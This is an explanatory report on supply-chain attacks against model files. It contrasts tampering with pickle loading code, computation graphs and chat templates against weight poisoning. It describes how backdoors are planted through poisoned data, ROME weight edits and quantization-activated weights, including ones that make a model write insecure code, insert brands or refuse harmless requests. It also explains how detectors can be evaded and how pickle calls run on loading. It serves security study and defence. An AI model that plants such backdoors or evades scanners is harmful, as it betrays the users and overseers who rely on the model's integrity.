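# Tampering with the instructions in machine learning model files, compared with poisoning the weights

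## What a model file contains and which parts of it are instructions

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by training on examples. People share trained models as files, which often contain more than these numbers. They can include a program that rebuilds the model in memory, a list of the operations that turn an input into an output, and, for a language model, a small script that formats a conversation as text. Software executes or interprets all three, so someone who can alter the files can change how the model behaves, or run code on the computer that opens them, without changing the learned numbers. In poisoning, the attacker changes those numbers by corrupting the training data or editing them directly, which makes the harmful behavior part of the function.

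Both kinds of attack depend on people using models that somebody else made. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of money and computing, so engineers download a trained one and use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosts more than 1.8 million models. A download may be one file or a folder of files. The term *model artifact* covers everything that people distribute as "the model": weights, loading program, graph, template and configuration.

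### The four parts of an artifact

For a defender, the useful facts about each part are which software reads it and when. Write the artifact as

A = (L, G, T, θ)

where L is the loading program, G the computational graph, T the chat template and θ the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, use the pair (θ, T), which is enough for the attack they study. The two extra letters make room for files that carry a loading program or a graph.

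The weights θ are the learned numbers, which a file stores in arrays called tensors. The software that runs the model, called the runtime, multiplies and adds these numbers but does not execute them as instructions. A change in θ therefore takes effect only through operations that another part of the system supplies.

The loading program L runs when a user opens the file. The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, whose files are programs for a small stack machine. Some of their instructions can import and run *callables*, which are Python functions or classes. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides loading into three stages. The machine learning framework first finds the pickle program, which may be inside a ZIP or TAR archive. The stack machine then interprets the program, and finally the resulting objects form the model. Most of this activity is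 legitimate, because a model in memory consists of nested Python objects that have to be rebuilt when the file is loaded.

The graph G runs at every inference, meaning each time the model processes an input. It consists of operations, called nodes, and the connections between them. The documentation of ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks, gives linear regression as an example: one node multiplies the input x by a matrix a, and a second adds a vector c, so the output is y = xa + c. In a trained model, a and c are weights. An ONNX file stores such constants separately from the nodes, in a list of *initializers* (described in the developer documentation page *onnx format*). Inserting a third node after the addition changes the function the file computes, while a and c stay the same.

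SavedModel, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, makes the same split on disk. One file, `saved_model.pb`, holds the program, and a separate directory holds the trained values. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, a SavedModel runs without the code that built the model, and no Python code goes into the file. TensorFlow traces the developer's Python function once, records the operations it performs, and saves the record as a graph. The operations available in the runtime therefore determine what an altered graph can do.

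The chat template T also runs at every inference, before the graph. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template adds the markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies. Most templates use Jinja2, a general templating language with loops, conditionals and variables. A developer's blog post, NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, puts the template that ships with Google's Gemma model at about 250 lines and concludes that any chat application has to include a Jinja2 interpreter.

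Put together, a language model's output for a conversation m is

y = G(θ, T(m))

with T taken to include the step that cuts the text into tokens. For a model that has no template, such as an image classifier, this shrinks to y = G(θ, x). Either way an attacker can change y by replacing G or T while θ stays as it was. L does not appear in the formula because it has normally finished before the first message arrives. But it produces the objects that the formula uses, and in the case of pickle it can also do things on the computer that have nothing to do with the model.

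Configuration fits this scheme less neatly. GGUF, a single-file format popular for running language models on ordinary computers, stores a long list of settings next to the weights. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, includes among them the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the base frequency of the position encoding. No software executes these values, but the runtime uses them to assemble its calculation, and a wrong value changes it, so they are closest to G.

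### Bytecode in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, bytecode is a compact set of instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple processor. Pickle's instructions, called opcodes, fit that description. So does the compiled Python code that a Keras file can contain. Keras is a library for building neural networks, and it lets a developer define a "Lambda layer" from any Python function and save the compiled function with the model. TorchScript, a PyTorch format, belongs in the same group because it stores a model's code in a restricted form of Python for PyTorch's own interpreter. Kellas and colleagues list pickle, TorchScript and HDF5, the container that older Keras files use, as formats that permit executable metadata or callbacks during loading.

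Graph nodes and template code are bytecode only in a broad sense. A node is a record that names an operation and its inputs, and a template is readable text, but the runtime carries out both, so an attacker who edits either one changes what the runtime does. *Serialized instructions* is a better name for this broad category, which covers any part of an artifact that software executes or interprets. This report covers bytecode in both the narrow and broad senses.

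Instructions in a GGUF file are easy to mistake for data. The specification allows thirteen types of metadata value, all integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, strings or arrays, and has no type for code. The chat template is stored as a string under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`, and the file parser handles it the same way as the author's name or the license. It runs as a program when the chat application passes it to the Jinja2 interpreter.

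### Which formats carry which parts

The table gives the usual contents of each format.

| Format | Loading program L | Graph G | Chat template T | Weights θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch file based on pickle | Yes, as pickle opcodes | Usually not; the calculation is in library code | No | Yes |
| TorchScript | Can carry code that runs at loading | Yes, as code for PyTorch's interpreter | No | Yes |
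| SafeTensors | No | No | No | Yes |
| ONNX | No | Yes | No | Yes, as initializers |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | No Python code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keras | Sometimes, through Lambda layers | Yes, as a description of the layers | No | Yes |
| GGUF | No | No; names an architecture and its settings | Yes | Yes |

Of the formats compared here, SafeTensors stores the least, by design. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle, and a file contains little besides raw numbers and a header in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the format as pure data with no embedded executable logic. The library that loads the file supplies the operations.

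GGUF also leaves the operations to the runtime. A GGUF file names an architecture, such as `llama` or `falcon`, and the runtime uses its own implementation of it. The specification describes a stored computation graph as a future extension that still needs discussion and might require a new version of the format. If the maintainers adopt it, an attacker will be able to edit the graph, which today's GGUF files do not contain.

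Qin and colleagues divide formats into "code-based" ones such as pickle, whose files contain instructions for rebuilding objects, and "data-based" ones such as SafeTensors, GGUF and Protocol Buffers, whose content has to fit a fixed schema. This division is sound for what happens when a file is loaded but is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. GGUF counts as data-based but carries a program that runs with every message, and SavedModel and ONNX files, which use Protocol Buffers, carry whole computation graphs.

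Each row in the table describes a single file, but users download artifacts, which can contain several files. A repository that offers SafeTensors weights for a chat model normally keeps the template in a separate text file. Many repositories also hold two copies of the weights, because publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file in place for people whose software requires it. These artifacts still include a loading program in the pickle file, even if a user opens only the SafeTensors copy.

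### How common the formats are

Kellas and colleagues sampled Hugging Face on ten dates over roughly two years, each time taking the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By the last sample, in March 2025, the number of repositories had grown to 16,661, and about 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered a SafeTensors copy, so the total overstates how often people ran a pickle program. Repositories with pickle alone still had over 400 million downloads a month.

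A more recent study by Qin and colleagues found a much lower share. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 files in all. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which covers popular repositories of any age. The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues identified files by extension, while Qin and colleagues used extensions to find suspected pickle files and then excluded 580 that turned out not to need pickle. Publishers of new models seem to have largely moved to other formats, but pickle's share of everything in use has not necessarily fallen to 9%, because people still download old files. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle-based file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

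GGUF dominates among *quantized* models, whose publishers have rounded the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories as of April 2026, and put GGUF's share of quantized model distributions on the platform at about 89.5%. Together, the files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. These totals include unpopular repositories, so they cannot be compared with the pickle percentages.

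The developers of large models typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers or other companies produce the quantized versions that people run. *EvoCache* (2026) reports an audit of the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on August 22, 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers, and those models accounted for 74.8% of downloads among the relevant repositories. The audit also grouped versions of the same model from different publishers at the same quantization setting. In 724 of the 738 groups, the publishers shared no byte-identical model file. Two publishers' copies of a model will therefore usually differ even if neither has been tampered with, and a user who chooses one also gets whatever template its publisher put in.

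### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen input, the *trigger*, is present. If f is the original model and f′ the altered one, then f′(x) equals f(x) or is close to it for inputs without the trigger, and is whatever the attacker wants for inputs with it. The trigger might be a patch of pixels in an image or an ordinary phrase in a request. An ordinary phrase helps the attacker because the victim may supply it without knowing.

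Under this definition, the condition "if the trigger is present" can be spread across millions of numbers in θ or written as an explicit test in G or T. Fogel and colleagues observe that security research has looked for backdoors almost exclusively in the weights. Not all tampering creates a backdoor. For example, a loading program can steal passwords whenever someone opens the file, without any trigger.

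*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered attempts in which the attacker's intended behavior appears:

attack success rate = (triggered attempts with the intended behavior) / (all triggered attempts)

If an attacker wants a chatbot to insert a particular link, and it does so in 80 of 100 conversations that contain the trigger, the attack's success rate is 80%. That rate means little without the rate for inputs that lack the trigger, because a model that inserts the link everywhere would also score well but would be easy to notice. Results from different experiments are also not always comparable. Fogel and colleagues report how often a model outputs an attacker's web address as a success rate, but they measure another attack by how far factual accuracy falls. That fall is not a success rate, since the untouched model also gets some questions wrong.

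### How MITRE and RAND classify model manipulation

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, which has the older wording, lists three ways to alter a model: poisoning it by changing the weights, modifying its architecture, and embedding malware that may run when the model loads. On July 31, 2026, MITRE added a fourth, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", which appears in the current data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). It covers templates, tokenizer settings, embedded system instructions and the formatting of tool calls, and it mentions GGUF.

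With that addition, the catalogue closely matches A = (L, G, T, θ). "Poison AI Model" concerns θ, "Modify AI Model Architecture" concerns G, "Embed Malware" mostly concerns L, and the new entry concerns T. Poisoning fits least well. *Data poisoning* means changing the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, and *weight-level poisoning* means giving the weights a harmful behavior by any means, whether poisoned training or direct editing. MITRE's "Poison AI Model" includes training on poisoned data, but "Training Data Poisoning" is a separate technique outside the group. There is reason to separate them, because someone who plants bad examples in a public dataset never has to handle the finished artifact.

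MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. It grades "Embed Malware" as "Realized" and the other three ways of manipulating a model as "Demonstrated", which is a lower grade. Kellas and colleagues reported in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. They knew of no real-world attacks through SavedModel or ONNX, although both formats permit operations that an attacker could abuse. This record may undercount tampering with graphs and templates because, according to Fogel and colleagues, the scanners on the major platforms check mainly for unsafe loading and do not examine the meaning of bundled metadata such as templates.

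RAND, an American policy research organization, uses a broader category, *Model Manipulation*, which covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals" a pre-trained model and embeds malicious functionality in its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. Weights and architecture correspond to θ and G, and configuration is closest to T. RAND does not list the loading program separately, but it mentions tampered serialization as one route to manipulation, along with stolen credentials, insiders and compromised suppliers. Theft is a different kind of harm, because a model can be stolen without being altered. The execution environment is outside the artifact, so an attacker who controls the server can change what a model does without changing any file in A, and inspecting those files will not reveal the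 attack.

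## Poisoning a model through its training data or its weights

An attacker can poison the weights θ by corrupting the training data, by editing or retraining a finished model, or by publishing weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them. Corrupting the data requires only a way to get examples into the training set. Editing and retraining require a copy of the weights and some computing power, and the attacker then has to persuade people to use the altered copy.

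### Poisoned training data

Backdoors in neural networks go back at least to 2013, when, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a Trojan, activated by a particular input sequence, in a network's weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later research. In its scenario, a customer sends a network's architecture and training images to an outside company. The company returns trained weights, and the customer accepts them if they are accurate enough on test images that the company has never seen.

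In this scenario the customer fixes the architecture, but the company may train the model however it likes. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer. The attacker cannot add these parts, and instead has to find weights that make the ordinary network give normal answers and also respond to the trigger. Someone who can edit the graph does not face this restriction.

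To find such weights, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labeled them as the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set. They first tried this on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger, and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to make one digit pass for another. The networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images, and they misclassified clean images at most 0.17 percentage points more often than an honestly trained network.

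A second experiment used a detector for American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker's design, the poisoned detector classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector, so a customer who tested only clean images would have had little reason to reject the poisoned one. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

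The digit attack worked even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. A company that runs the training can easily arrange that, but an outsider who wants to poison a language model cannot write a tenth of the public web. In earlier experiments on *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. If an attack required a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

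In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

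The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, so each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

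The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect it, probably because larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

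Souly and colleagues found similar results in smaller experiments. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

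Getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and they do not know whether a behavior more useful to an attacker, such as sabotaging code in particular circumstances, would need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they do not claim to have shown a complete attack. The figure of 250 applies to this backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and larger models might need more or fewer.

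### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who already has the finished model can change its weights directly, without touching the training data. Crude changes are easy to make but also easy to notice. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes a small classifier that estimates whether a photograph shows a husky. Raising a single number in its last layer made it label practically any picture a husky. The blogger then trained the model a little further on two images to teach it that a purple dot means "husky". The model learned this, but its accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from the mid-80s to 71%.

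A more precise edit requires knowing where the model stores the association the attacker wants to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the internal representation of the subject so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored the internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately.

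Their editing method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats one matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject is the key, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the subject by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the internal vectors.
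2. Search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's normal output, while changing as little as possible of what the model otherwise associates with the subject.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, with as little disturbance as possible to the other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

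Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives v*, as intended. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text and reduces the update's effect on them. The update is called rank-one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, m + n numbers determine the update, but it can change all m × n entries.

On a test of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the exact statement but only 47.2% when the question was paraphrased. Each ROME edit stores one association, and because the edit depends on the subject's key, a prompt that doesn't mention the subject should not retrieve it. Researchers still use the method. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B.

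The best-known malicious use is a demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin, *PoisonGPT*. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Then they uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the scheme relied on victims mistyping or misreading it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin announced what it contained.

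Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks would not catch such a model. On ToxiGen, the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by only 0.1%. Their claim is probably true, but this result is weak support for it, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language and there was no reason to expect one false statement about the moon to affect the score. A test that included the question would have exposed the edit, but nobody can test every fact. Huynh and Hardouin's employer, Mithril Security, also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was developing a tool for proving where models come from. PoisonGPT had no separate trigger phrase, since the question itself brought out the false answer. An edit that needs so few numbers does not have to be in the published weights, because a loading program can apply it when someone opens the file.

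### Weights that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can also use quantization to hide a change. If a quantizer rounds to whole numbers, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere between them without affecting the rounded model. With billions of weights to adjust this way, two models can behave differently at full precision and still be identical after rounding.

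An attacker can exploit this by training a model to misbehave, then retraining it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The attacker publishes the retrained model, which passes its tests at full precision, but the misbehavior returns when someone quantizes it. That person may be an honest volunteer who converts popular models to GGUF, so the attacker never touches the file that users run.

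Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding schemes. The most widely used GGUF schemes, called k-quants, process weights in blocks of 256 and choose the rounding scale for each part of a block by optimization. The safe range for one weight therefore depends on its neighbors, and the attacker cannot calculate it exactly. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that an estimate is enough. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on nine k-quant data types with 2 to 6 bits per weight. The table gives their results for Llama when a single set of weights had to work against all nine types.

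| What the attacker wants | Measure | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized (range over nine types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Replies that refuse | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% |
| Insertion of a brand name | Replies that mention the brand | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% |

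At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. Egashira and colleagues summarize the attacks as differences of 88.7, 30.1 and 85.0 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized models. Each figure is for the quantization type, out of nine, where the attack worked best. For brand insertion, the difference was only 23 points with the least favorable type. Quantization itself triggers the behavior, so the percentages apply to ordinary requests without a trigger phrase.

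The method also worked against safety training. In small instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, harmful requests designed to get around the safeguards succeeded 0% to 14.7% of the time at full precision and 75.0% to 93.7% of the time after 4-bit quantization. The attack method was less effective with quantization methods outside GGUF. With HQQ and GPTQ, the insecure-code attack still worked to a considerable extent, but brand insertion barely rose above 1%.

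Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them disrupts the attack, because it pushes weights out of their chosen ranges. Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored normal code security in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without much loss of quality. For Llama, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage, so the right level varies by model and takes experiment to find. A simpler precaution is to test the quantized file that will run, since a model can pass at full precision and still be unsafe once quantized.

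### Why the weights do not reveal the backdoor's purpose

A person can read the condition that triggers a backdoor if it is written into a graph or a template, but not if it is in the weights. Training on poisoned examples changes a great many weights slightly to make the attacker's answer more likely on triggered inputs, while the clean examples preserve the model's other answers. The condition exists only in how the weights combine when the network processes an input. A single weight has no meaning on its own, and it usually also contributes to the model's ordinary outputs.

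Researchers who already know the trigger can often find traces of it in the model. In one of their digit networks, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that had specialized in the bright pixels. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign detector, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in BERT, an older language model. BERT's attention, the mechanism that weighs the words in a text against one another, concentrated on the trigger words when the input contained them, so an inspector without the trigger would not see the pattern.

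Even a clear trace of a backdoor may not cause the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that had a harmless backdoor, which made them continue English prompts in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the output. Other features carried the signal through the network, and another set tracked the language of the reply.

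A backdoor can also respond to words other than its planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also produced the harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues, however, tried phrases that resembled their triggers and found that the models mostly behaved normally. How exact a learned trigger is probably depends on the training examples. In both cases the weights hold a statistical tendency, which an inspector can measure by running the model but cannot find written in the weights as a rule.

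### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that trains a yes-or-no classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about whether the client could find out, which depend on what the client can examine.

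"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to put a backdoor in any classifier so that a client who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot detect it. The construction adds a routine that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. No efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof relies on a basic assumption of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, the construction does not hide the added routine from someone who reads the network's structure. It is also closer to a change in the graph than to poisoned weights, because the routine runs alongside the original classifier.

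The stronger result covers a client who has the full description of the network, including its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for particular simple networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. In the main construction, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the source of randomness. Detecting this would require solving certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A second version, for another type of one-hidden-layer network, relies on a different statistical problem being hard.

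Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept. It does not cover large language models, whose training adjusts every layer. The theorem rules out a detector guaranteed to work on every model, but it does not imply that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. The researchers suggest that such poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, since existing statistical methods can pick up its traces. They also propose neutralizing a backdoor without finding it, by averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input can be.

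### How well current detectors work

Practical detectors target the backdoors that attackers are likely to build. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats working without this knowledge as essential for practical use. The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples. It has the model generate text without a prompt, searches the output for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention.

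*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six other models, in which the trigger led to insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to AI News, the scanner did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, although ICLScan must be given the target behavior in advance.

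Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even with no false alarms among the 13, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, at the 95% confidence level. A rate of just 1% would mean about 18,000 false alarms if Hugging Face scanned 1.8 million models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a blind test of eight models in which its scanner identified all three backdoored ones but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

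How well Microsoft's approach works may also depend on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the approach's sampling step on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but a scanner cannot reconstruct a trigger that almost never appears in its samples.

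Another approach is to monitor a model while it runs. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

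*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows most clearly how much difference an informed attacker can make. It describes a way to find a trigger without running the model, by ranking every token in the vocabulary with a statistic computed from the fine-tuned model's weights. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, including designs made after the researchers had finalized the method. When the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 0 of 16 cases, and the attacker could evade the method without weakening the backdoor. In eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at some single location in the weights, but the overall ranking no longer identified it.

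## Changing the instructions that run when a model is loaded

The loading program L runs on the victim's computer as soon as somebody opens the file, so an attacker who controls L does not need to train a backdoor or hide one from a detector. In pickle, the format attackers use most, L can call almost any Python function installed on that computer, so the harm can be done before the model processes any input.

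### How the pickle machine works

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, that Python's pickle module runs in order, with no loops or conditions. The interpreter, which Kellas and colleagues call the Pickle Machine, keeps intermediate results on a *stack*, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. Some opcodes push a value onto the stack, and others take values off and combine them. The machine also has a *memo*, a numbered store for values the program may need again. At the STOP opcode, the machine returns the object on top of the stack to the software that opened the file. For a model file, that object is usually the model or a dictionary of its weights.

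Numbers, strings and lists have their own opcodes and need no outside code. The machine needs a callable to rebuild more complicated objects, such as tensors and neural network layers, and it mostly uses five opcodes to do this.

| Opcode | What it uses | What it does | What it leaves on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | The names of a module and a callable, written in the file after the opcode | Imports the callable | The callable |
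| STACK_GLOBAL | The same two names, taken from the stack | Imports the callable | The callable |
| REDUCE | A callable and its arguments | Calls it | The return value |
| NEWOBJ | A class and its arguments | Creates an object through the class's `__new__` method | The new object |
| BUILD | An object and a record of its saved state | Sets the object's attributes | The same object |

For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues checked pickle's opcodes by hand for any that could lead to code execution. Their list also includes NEWOBJ_EX, a variant of NEWOBJ that accepts named arguments, and two older opcodes, OBJ and INST, that create objects in a similar way.

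A legitimate file uses the same opcodes. PyTorch, for example, usually keeps a model's weights in an `OrderedDict`, a class from Python's standard library. To rebuild one, the pickle program imports the class with GLOBAL, pushes an empty tuple of arguments and calls the class with REDUCE. This leaves an empty ordered dictionary on the stack. Later opcodes fill it with tensors, which the program rebuilds by calling PyTorch functions.

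Whoever saves the file chooses these calls. When Python pickles an object, it runs the object's `__reduce__` method, if the class defines one. The method returns a function and its arguments, pickle writes both into the file, and the machine calls the function when the file is loaded. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a tensor class that names a function for reading weights from disk. The format doesn't restrict the choice to functions that rebuild objects, so a file can also name one that runs an operating-system command.

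The number of callables that legitimate models need varies a lot. Kellas and colleagues examined models from 16 software libraries. A model for CONCH, a medical imaging library, imported three callables and called two of them. The 51 models for YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, imported 63 different callables between them and called 11. An inspector who finds an import or a call in a model file therefore learns very little until they know which function it is.

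### A harmless pickle, opcode by opcode

The linear regression y = xa + c needs only two numbers. If a is 2 and c is 5, a developer could save them as the Python dictionary {'a': 2, 'c': 5}. In version 2 of the pickle protocol, which many PyTorch files use, the pickled dictionary is 28 bytes long. Python's `pickletools` module lists the opcodes in a file without running them. The table is based on that listing and adds the stack after each step, with the top at the right.

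| Byte | Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 2 | Declares the protocol version | (empty) |
| 2 | EMPTY_DICT | Pushes an empty dictionary | {} |
| 3 | BINPUT 0 | Records the top item in memo slot 0 | {} |
| 5 | MARK | Pushes a marker | {}, mark |
| 6 | BINUNICODE 'a' | Pushes a string | {}, mark, 'a' |
| 12 | BINPUT 1 | Records the top item in memo slot 1 | {}, mark, 'a' |
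| 14 | BININT1 2 | Pushes a small integer | {}, mark, 'a', 2 |
| 16 | BINUNICODE 'c' | Pushes a string | {}, mark, 'a', 2, 'c' |
| 22 | BINPUT 2 | Records the top item in memo slot 2 | {}, mark, 'a', 2, 'c' |
| 24 | BININT1 5 | Pushes a small integer | {}, mark, 'a', 2, 'c', 5 |
| 26 | SETITEMS | Moves everything above the marker into the dictionary, in pairs, and removes the marker | {'a': 2, 'c': 5} |
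| 27 | STOP | Returns the top item | (empty) |

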